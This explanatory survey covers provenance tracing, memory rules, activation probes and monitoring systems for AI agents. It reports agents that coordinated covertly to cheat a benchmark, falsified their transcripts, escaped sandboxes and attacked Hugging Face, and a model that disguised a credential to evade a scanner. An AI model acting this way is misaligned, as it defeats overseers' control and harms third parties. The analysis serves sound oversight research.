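*SafeFlow* (2026) passes labels along with messages between agents and with items retrieved from memory, and a model's explanation can't remove those labels. GAAP keeps a history of what an agent has disclosed across tasks, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

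*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which looks for these links after a run. NeuroTaint saves its record of sources with the agent's memory and reloads it in the next session. When the agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the text of the tool call with each possible source, looking for copied passages and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it checks whether the source could have changed the agent's decision without leaving matching text in the call.

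Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves, half of which contained a real link between an untrusted source and an action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 links and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES found 108 links and raised 106 false alarms, but it is designed to block risky paths, not to establish whether information travelled along them. NeuroTaint did worst on Mem0, a memory system, where it missed three of ten links. Repeated rewording and delays between sessions can make a link too weak to detect.

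### Removing an item and running the step again

Even an accurate record shows that an item was available, but not whether the agent relied on it. To test reliance, the harness can restore the saved state, replace one item with neutral text and let the agent decide again. In the earlier invented example, the agent paid supplier B in 90% of runs with the note and 30% without it.

The rerun has to start before the agent first read the note. If it keeps Thursday's CoT, which also contains the claim that the supplier is approved, removing the note changes little. Cai and colleagues suggest replacing the note with wording such as "No relevant information found", which preserves the format but might itself prompt an agent to search further or ask the user.

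Because the agent's behaviour varies, a single rerun proves little. With 30 runs of each version, the difference in the example has a standard error of 10 percentage points:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.10

This is precise enough to detect a large effect. To measure an effect of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5, an investigator would need about 350 runs of each version. Testing 20 items separately with 30 runs each takes 600 runs, plus 30 runs with all the items in place. If each run reads 50,000 tokens, investigating one payment takes over 31 million tokens.

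Testing items one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If the store contains both "supplier B approved" and "paid supplier B, no problems", the agent might pay with either note alone. Removing one would then make no difference, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair would take far more work, since 20 items form 190 pairs. A backward trace can reduce this number by identifying notes that come from the same source, which the investigator can then remove together.

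NeuroTaint uses less compute than rerunning the agent. It describes the changed context to another model and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. These questions use 457 tokens on average. NeuroTaint found 37 of 40 links in which a source changed the agent's decision without appearing in the tool call. But Cai and colleagues labelled the scenarios by what the source was meant to influence, not by what happened in reruns, so the result doesn't show how well the model's predictions match the agent's behaviour.

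For everyday monitoring, it probably makes sense to start with the trace and the question that takes little compute, and save full reruns for serious incidents. A rerun also requires the original model, so a customer may be unable to do one after the provider retires that model.

### Rules for writing to memory

All these methods work better if the memory store contains fewer unsupported notes. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) gives reasons for the memory rules described earlier and makes the ban on editing by agents a separate, fourth principle. Without this ban, an agent that is rewarded based on its own account of its work might improve the account instead of the work. Users may want to add or delete memories to protect their privacy, stop the agent from repeating something or give it an example of what to avoid. If memories aren't separate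 from the rest of the system, nobody can be sure that a memory has been completely deleted, as researchers have found when trying to remove facts from a model's weights. DeChant also wants users to be able to search memories and ask questions about them, including how one event differed from another.

DeChant acknowledges some tension between letting users change memories and forbidding agents from changing them. Something has to edit a memory while creating it, and the restriction on the agent applies afterwards. In the invoice example, the note was already bad when it was written, so a ban on later edits would only have preserved it.

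Proposals from 2026 add conditions on writing to memory and on how long a note remains valid. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes labels that limit who can use a memory, so that one user's preferences or a group's confidential instructions don't reach other sessions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends expiry dates for stored notes. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend human review, or temporarily stopping memory updates, when risk builds up over a long interaction.

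A scope limit could keep supplier B's approval away from other agents, but the invoice agent would still see it. A 90-day expiry date wouldn't help either, because the payment came three days later. Reviewing the note before it was stored could have prevented the payment, but only if the reviewer also saw the failed account comparison. A reviewer who saw only "supplier B approved" would probably accept it.

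A firm could require review only for notes that authorise payments or other serious actions, and let the agent save others, such as a supplier's preferred invoice format, without review. This classification can miss risky notes, since an apparently harmless note about a new account number can also lead to a payment.

### Storage, privacy and altered logs

A complete trace needs a lot of data. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, and that several companies hold parts of the record without sharing them. They recommend more detailed logging for high-stakes agents and less for agents that summarise meetings. This saves money, but a trace from a high-stakes agent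 may then end at a note written by a low-stakes agent, whose logs are less detailed.

The logs also contain whatever the agent read, including personal data. Srikumar and Nguyen want rules on what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it. These rules can make tracing harder. If the bank deletes a document at a customer's request, a later investigator may find a note based on it but have no way to check whether the note was accurate.

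MemLineage's log keeps every entry's hash, even after a deletion, and adds a signed marker with the reason for the deletion. A firm could in principle erase an entry's text and keep proof that the entry existed. The trace would then show that an entry was deleted, but not what the agent had read.

An agent that can write to the log might alter it, just as it might alter its notes. In a log like MemLineage's, each new checkpoint depends on all the earlier entries, so anyone who kept an old checkpoint can detect a change. This protection assumes that the agent can't modify the logging program or obtain other authors' signing keys. An agent that can run commands with full access to the same computer might be able to do either, so the log and the keys should be on a system that the agent can't reach. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they reviewed had any reported protection against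 altered records.

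## Monitoring systems that follow agents over long runs

Someone has to notice an action before anyone can trace it, and noticing is harder when many agents each do part of the reasoning. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days, gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw CoT, and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI published its own findings the same day, attributing the incident mainly to an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, operating under reduced safeguards.

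### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited with the specified flaw.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all had access to the same service for downloading software. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave text there for other agents and asked them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the service.

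The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face on July 11 mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face locked them out two days later.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts. This belief came from their reading of the ExploitGym paper, and hundreds of agents worked for days based on it. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

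### What a single agent's reasoning showed

Many of the agents were candid in their CoTs. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. A monitor that read either CoT would have had good reason to raise an alarm.

But OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't active in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article. The incident is therefore evidence of a gap in monitoring coverage, but little evidence of whether a CoT monitor would have missed the attack.

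In their CoTs, the agents also gave reasons for joining. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail.

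A single CoT was less reliable about what other agents had done:

- The agent that started the board saw others posting and concluded that they had all discovered messaging at the same time. It apparently didn't realise how far it had inspired them.
- That agent later passed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent reasoned that it didn't need to inspect a piece of source code because its predecessor had confirmed that this was already done. A monitor could see where the claim came from but not how thorough the inspection had been.
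- One agent lost part of its recent history when its environment reset. It then found its own messages on the board and reasoned that it couldn't remember sending them.

Much like the invoice agent on Thursday, the third agent had its earlier conclusions in writing but no longer had the reasoning behind them.

### What only the message board showed

The board showed how large the effort was and how the agents divided the work. By July 10, most messages were about ways to trick the scorer. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of messages and files were about Hugging Face.

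The agent that took over the notes became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that came from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. An agent at the end of such a chain might know only which agent had written to it.

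Some agents also ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers with little budget left, and the volunteers' results went to the board. If a monitor saw only a volunteer's actions, it might mistake the damage for a malfunction. The volunteer's CoT could explain the decision, as when one wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But the monitor would need access to the board to identify who had organised the experiment and who used the result.

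Agents also treated the board as an authority. One asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and another refused because it considered the email social engineering. In a different case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead, reasoning that nobody had vetoed the plan. A monitor that didn't know how short the deadline was could mistake this reasoning for evidence that the others had approved.

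When agents noticed a problem, they sometimes reported it to the board instead of to a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none of them did so.

However, the board could be misleading without the transcripts. Its messages were heavily abbreviated, and Wijk and colleagues first mistook "PHASEONE", part of two agents' names, for a project stage. Agents could also post under each other's names, and one did so by accident, triggering an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages cryptographically, but one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

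### Matching messages to their writers

The investigators learned the most by combining the two records. They initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check for gaps, they sampled messages from the board and looked for transcripts from the agents that wrote them. They matched only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript. OpenAI later matched six of the 15.

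Most of the relevant agents were therefore missing from the first set. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for the board's location. Some were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely agent. They estimate that the final set contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, with some of the rest lost when environments reset.

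With the first set, Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how sophisticated the coordination was and didn't know that agents had falsified tool calls. An investigator who reads only the transcripts that look suspicious may find real misconduct but misjudge how the agents worked together.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading. Their analysis used about $400,000 in API credits and ran to over a thousand pages. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving out much of the data for a chart and inventing differences between two datasets.

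The analysts also tended to accept the perspective of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

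About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the analysts lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected it. Any company that has its own models monitor each other has this problem.

### From single actions to whole runs

OpenAI had already concluded that checking actions one at a time was inadequate for long runs. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes problems with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. When a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model explained its purpose openly in its CoT and in comments to the user.

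In another case, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the project's public instructions asked for results on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post on GitHub. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep them aligned for longer.

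OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it finds that the model is getting around a restriction, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI recreated a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But the model didn't necessarily attempt the same action each time, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

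This account came out a week after the Hugging Face attack. A monitor for one internal deployment couldn't help in evaluations that ran without one.

### OpenAI's four layers

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) introduced a broader system with four layers. The early layers use little compute and scan a lot of activity, while the later ones examine fewer cases more closely. The table is based on accounts by NDTV Profit and Diario TI.

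| Layer | What it examines | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Suspicious activity goes to layer 1, along with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1. Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, CoT and tool use | Signs of deception, unauthorised action or manipulated evaluations go to layer 2 |
| 2. Investigating agent | The purpose of the task and the transcripts from the agent's different context windows | It reconstructs events and can run code in isolation to test the evidence |
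| 3. Automated investigation | The transcripts together with network logs, other system records and earlier incidents | A security investigator decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI tunes the probes, which are small classifiers, to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It adds the random sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

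The 5% sample of unflagged activity adds little to the chance of catching any one bad case. If the probes flag 90% of bad cases (an invented figure), the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer to 90.5%. The sample is more useful for estimating how many bad cases the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three real problems in it, there are probably about 60 in all the unflagged activity, plus any the reviewer failed to recognise.

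OpenAI skips the probes for frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of Codex, and sends that activity straight to the reviewer. Both are among the sensitive workloads that get the fourth layer. For workloads without a fourth layer, the investigator in layer 2 can alert people directly.

Security investigators look for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. Reviewers compare their reports to find recurring problems.

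Later layers can only investigate what an earlier layer passes on. Suppose the reviewer flags 80% of bad cases and the next two layers each flag 95% of the bad cases they receive. About 72% of bad cases (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95) then reach a person. For the invoice agent, an investigator that could read Monday's transcript might find the failed account comparison, but no investigation starts unless the reviewer flags Thursday's payment.

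### Why checks run at compaction

In reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its context. At the end of a turn, the reviewer can judge a complete sequence of actions, along with what the agent tells the user about them.

According to Diario TI, the reviewer reads the same context the agent had when it acted. After compaction, that context may contain only a summary of the earlier work. Checking at compaction therefore lets the reviewer read the original reasoning and tool results before the summary replaces them. If the reviewer also receives the new summary, it can compare the two and notice, for example, that the summary left out a "probably".

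A single turn can last for hours, and an agent may do serious damage before the turn ends. OpenAI is therefore moving towards checking long turns at least every 30 minutes.

If one of these checks flags an attempt, OpenAI keeps the attempt in the training data and leaves its reward unchanged, so that the agent doesn't learn to hide its misconduct. Training also doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish. But the agent can still earn a reward for the misconduct, so OpenAI has to fix the faulty reward separately.

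### The replay and the September incident

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to stop the attack.

These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. A replay of a known incident is also weak evidence about unknown ones. OpenAI expanded the system after this incident, so its engineers already knew what kind of behaviour to catch. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, and the next agents might write less, as Astra often does. The replay can't measure how many false alarms the system raises in ordinary work, because it covers only one bad case.

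An incident in September is better evidence because it happened during a live training run. A model exploited a faulty setup of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days while it strengthened security, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

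The September case is still only one success, and it cannot show how many incidents the monitors missed. Unlike a payment based on a bad note, reaching the internet from a sealed environment breaks a clear rule and may leave traces in network logs.

### Coverage, delay and cost

A monitor can't catch problems in activity it doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and frontier training, and didn't cover every run with tool use. By October, OpenAI monitored all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and tool use for models at least as capable as Astra, as well as all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

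The delay has also shortened. In March, OpenAI reviewed its internal coding agents only after their sessions ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026).

| System | When it reads the agent's work | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agents, March 2026 | After the session | Human reviewers |
| Long-running internal model, July 2026 | During the session | The monitor can pause the session, and the user decides whether to resume |
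| Internal training and Codex use, October 2026 | After each turn and at compaction | Security and training teams, with automatic pauses for some critical alerts |

When paging is on, high-priority security alerts now typically reach a person within 15 minutes. In August, OpenAI also set a rule that staff should pause activity that has likely breached a critical security boundary if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which makes sense when an agent can do a lot in half an hour. But if false alarms are common, staff may be pressured to dismiss alerts quickly.

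OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. A smaller company might well monitor only some of its agents, and would then have to predict which ones are risky.

OpenAI has adapted the system for some external uses of its most capable models, but customers get less human oversight because OpenAI doesn't routinely send their flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A user might understand the task better than OpenAI's staff but know less about how models deceive people.

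### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also described systems that start with cheap probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in its roundup of papers from January 2026, compares the two:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Where the probes read | All layers of the network | One middle layer |
| What the system judges | The user's input and the model's output | The input only |
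| Type of misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |

Both systems look for people misusing a model, so they don't show how well either company can detect misconduct by its own agents. A monitor that judges only inputs could recognise a dangerous request, but it wouldn't detect an agent turning a harmless request into an attack. OpenAI's later layers are designed to detect that, and they need a record of what the agent did.

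Anthropic has internal systems for monitoring agents over long runs, and it claims they would have flagged the Mythos 5 incident. Like OpenAI's replay result, this claim is the company's own judgement, made after it knew what had happened.

### Slow behaviour over many sessions

An agent can spread an unwanted plan over many sessions so that no single check finds much. Suppose one agent in a thousand is misbehaving, and each session contains some small oddity that is twice as likely in a misbehaving agent as in an honest one. After one session, the probability of misconduct is only about 0.2%. After ten such sessions, if the oddities are independent, it is about 51%:

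Odds after ten sessions = (1 / 999) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.02

A monitor that starts afresh each session would estimate 0.2% in each of ten sessions and never raise an alarm. To combine the evidence across sessions, it would have to keep a record for each agent and recognise the same agent in a new session.

OpenAI's investigator can read across context windows, but it usually does so only after the reviewer has flagged something. Reading every agent's full history at every check would take too much compute. Keeping a running score for each agent would take less, and an investigation could start when the score passes a limit, even if no single session looks serious. For agents with a memory store, provenance records could show which earlier sessions to include in the investigation.

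### Group behaviour and shared state

The Hugging Face agents relied on external state that other agents had written. When an agent reads a message, the text appears in its transcript as a tool result, so a full-context monitor can see it. But the reasons for writing the message are in the sender's CoT, and its effects may appear in a third agent's actions. If each agent has its own monitor, the monitors could therefore cover every transcript without any of them seeing the whole plan.

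A monitor can detect some signs of group activity without reading any reasoning. It can count how many agents write to the same place, measure how fast the traffic grows and check whether agents with unrelated tasks start doing the same thing. The more than 1,000 messages sent in three hours on July 8 would have stood out in a system that OpenAI had intended only for downloading software.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the same software service to communicate in May, and there was an outage after agents compromised the service in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI did investigate the outage, and on July 6 it replaced the service and erased the messages. New agents started another board two days later, so erasing the messages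 hadn't removed the conditions that led agents to create the first one.

Layer 3 of OpenAI's current system could help here because it compares an agent's transcript with network logs and previous cases. But monitoring one board isn't enough, because the agents also exchanged files through outside services and left messages elsewhere in the same software service. Wijk and colleagues believe these other channels carried only a small share of the communication.

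A monitor also has to tell unwanted coordination from legitimate teamwork. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. A firm that wants its agents to share work would have to specify which agents may communicate and where. Any message outside those channels would then be suspicious, whatever it contained.

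### Agents that falsify their own records

The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with them. Some found ways to make the transcript show a false command or a false result. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were obvious, small-scale tests, but they can't rule out more skilful falsification because it would be harder to detect.

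For these steps, a monitor that read only the agents' actions would have seen false evidence. The CoT was more useful because the agents wrote openly about their tests, and the investigators found no agent planning to manipulate its CoT to fool the scorer. It isn't clear why the agents didn't try this. They may have learned from training that scorers don't read CoTs, or inferred it from the ExploitGym paper. An agent that expects a monitor to read its reasoning might try to falsify both its CoT and the evidence in its actions.

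Agents also edited or deleted log files within their own environments. This didn't affect the transcripts that the investigators used, because OpenAI recorded those separately. But agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, because they had already gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered many messages, but they can't rule it out.

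Network logs are a partial check on the transcript if the agent can't alter them. If the transcript shows a harmless command but the logs show traffic to an outside server at that moment, an investigator knows something is wrong. A misreported command that acts only within the agent's own environment may leave no trace in these logs.

The monitors also need protection. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks looking for ways agents could disable or subvert the system as it stood on July 21, and found several new vulnerabilities (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

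## Activation probes and training for more informative reasoning

OpenAI's monitoring system starts with activation probes, which read a property from a model's activations and so work even when the model writes no reasoning. Other researchers still monitor the written reasoning, but train models to reveal more in it.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect texts with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and run them through the model. At a chosen layer, the model produces a long list of numbers for each token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and averages them over the n tokens of the text:

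Score = (1/n) × Σ (w · x_j)

Probability = σ(score + b)

Here x_j is the list of activations for token j, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If score + b is 2, for example, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to make the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the model unchanged. Once trained, the probe raises an alarm when the probability passes a threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

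Averaging works badly on long texts, which matters for agents because their records can run to millions of tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The averaging probe missed 14% of the short attacks but almost all of those in very long prompts, where a few suspicious tokens barely change the average. Using the highest scores instead solved this problem but caused many false alarms. A compromise, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, did much better:

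| How the probe combines the token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest scores, added up over 20 learned patterns | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues recommend using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones. When the probe sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

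*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that uses a linear probe to screen conversations while the model is still writing its answer. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. When the researchers ran the system on real traffic without letting its verdicts affect users, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. An earlier system had refused 0.38%. The new system also used over 40 times less compute than a single large classifier that read every conversation.

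These figures show that probes can use little enough compute and raise few enough false alarms for a commercial product. They don't measure what share of the bad cases in real traffic the system caught, because nobody knows how many there were. Training a probe to detect an agent's own misconduct may also be harder than training one to detect misuse by people, because developers have fewer examples of agent misconduct.

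### Reading the model before a tool call

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2026) applied probes to agents at the moment they decide whether to use a tool. They built one probe to predict whether the next step requires a tool and another to predict how risky the tool call is, and tested both on two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

Their probes don't read the activations directly. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate small network, first rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any given moment:

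Features z = φ(W · h + c)

Probability that the step requires a tool = σ(w · z + b)

Here h is the average of the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action, W and c are parameters of the autoencoder, and φ is the function that sets most features to zero. The researchers did this at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma and joined the results. The risk probe works the same way but gives three probabilities, for low, medium and high risk. Features have the advantage that a person can name one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

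The data came from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains multi-step agent runs. Tatsat and Shater cut each record off just before the action to keep the outcome out of the probe's input. They used the dataset's reference action to determine whether the step required a tool. They used keywords to sort tools by risk: searching and reading counted as low, creating a file as medium, and sending an email, deleting an account or running commands as high.

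| Result on held-out data | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whether the step required a tool | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Steps requiring a tool that the probe missed | 26% | 25% |
| False alarms among steps requiring no tool | 23% | 32% |
| Accuracy on risk | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| High-risk calls that the probe recognised | 71% | 69% |

About 89% of the calls in the GPT-OSS test were low-risk, so a probe that always predicted "low" would have been nearly as accurate on risk as the one tested. The 71% accuracy on high-risk calls is more informative, although it comes from only 69 calls.

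The tool-need probe may be most useful for catching calls that an agent fails to make, since an action-only monitor would have no call to examine. In a replay of held-out tasks, GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions.

On a different benchmark, the tool-need probe matched the reference answers on 88% of GPT-OSS steps and 78% of Gemma steps without retraining. The risk probe matched them on less than half. In a simulated stock trade, for example, it rated all five steps as high-risk, including one that only looked up account information. A firm would therefore have to recalibrate such probes for its own tools.

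Tatsat and Shater also found that ordinary probes on the raw activations were more accurate on the held-out data than probes on sparse features, reaching about 81% on tool need for Gemma and 82% for GPT-OSS. They still prefer the sparse features because a reviewer can see what contributed to a warning. Some of the strongest features for risk concern passwords and logins, as expected. Those for tool need in GPT-OSS concern numbers, measurements and legal language, so the probe may partly detect the kind of task that usually requires a tool rather than a decision the model has made.

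### What a probe can't reach

Probes are useful for monitoring mainly because they give a signal before the agent acts and don't depend on the CoT. In runs like Astra's simulated attacks, where the model wrote only tool calls, a probe could still have read the model's activations.

But those activations reflect only what the model has in its context or learned in training. When the invoice agent pays supplier B on Thursday, it hasn't loaded Monday's record, so no probe can recover the failed account comparison. In the laptop example, the Python interpreter removed supplier B because of the blank delivery time, and the removal never appeared in the model's context. A probe might have detected something when the model wrote the 14-day limit into the script, but only if someone had trained one to detect unjustified limits. Tatsat and Shater explicitly exclude agent memory from their study.

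A probe can also find information that the model has but doesn't use. In the file-lock task, Qwen3-8B could identify an unchanged file as locked with near-perfect accuracy, but it still tried to move such files. Tatsat and Shater removed the ten strongest features from the GPT-OSS probe's input at ten steps, and the probe's prediction reversed at four of them. This shows that the probe relies on those features. To test whether the model also relies on them, researchers would have to change them while the model runs and see whether it makes a different call.

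### Training for a more informative CoT

Ordinary reinforcement learning only sometimes improves monitorability. Anwar and colleagues instead train for it directly, in a separate stage after a model's usual training. They aim for a CoT that lets a reader predict the output better than the prompt alone does. They measure this by the mutual information between the CoT and the output, given the prompt.

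The model answers each prompt several times, which produces n pairs of a CoT and an output. For each pair, the training program calculates how much more likely the output is after its own CoT than after an average one:

Reward = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z_k) over all n CoTs)]

Here x is the prompt, o is the output, z is the CoT that came with it, z_k is the k-th of the n CoTs, and |o| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose one of four attempts gives the one-token answer "D". The probability of "D" is 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98. If "D" had a probability of 0.3 after all four CoTs, the reward would be zero, because reading the CoT would not help a monitor predict the answer.

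Anwar and colleagues refine the training by capping the highest rewards for each prompt, so that it concentrates on the less informative CoTs. They also penalise the model for changing which output follows from a given CoT. Without this penalty, it could earn the reward by inventing a private code, in which innocuous words reliably predict the output but mean nothing to a human reader. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

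More information about the output isn't necessarily the information a monitor wants. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, splits the total into two parts:

Information about the output = information about the property the monitor looks for + information about everything else

A CoT could therefore reveal more about how a program is organised without revealing that the program cheats. In the paper's experiments, monitors generally became more accurate as mutual information rose, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this improvement.

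### Three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose CoTs had become less informative. The first was gpt-oss-120b after training that rewarded short reasoning. On difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings.

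The second was the small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide the cheating from a monitor. The third was a version of gpt-oss-120b acting as a customer-support agent for an invented company. Training on synthetic documents had taught it to deny known product defects, and other documents had described a monitor that reads its CoT. After this training, it reasoned, for instance, that the company had published no notice about a defect, so the correct answer was "no".

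| | Coding: before | Coding: after | Support: before | Support: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, or denial of a known defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these cases the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| False alarms among other cases | 2.9% | 3.9% | 9.4% | 0.8% |

In the coding test, the share of answers in which the model cheated successfully and the monitor missed it fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed well over half of the remaining cases. The support results also varied considerably between training runs.

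To find out why the trained model cheated less, the researchers gave its CoTs to the original model. The original model then solved 48% of the coding problems, compared with 12% when it used its own CoTs. So the training mainly changed which reasoning the model wrote, and that reasoning led to honest solutions. Less cheating is welcome, but a developer who trains a model to write a more open CoT may also change its behaviour. Without the penalty for changing what follows from a CoT, the model cheated even less, but it solved only 21% of the problems and the monitor's false alarm rate rose to 20%.

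The method also helped probes. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had deliberately degraded, then tried to predict partway through the CoT whether the final response would be unsafe. On one safety benchmark, a probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) rose from 71% to 80%, and the stronger of two CoT monitors improved from 64% to 75%. The method can also make reasoning longer. On a set of ethical questions, another model's CoTs roughly doubled in length.

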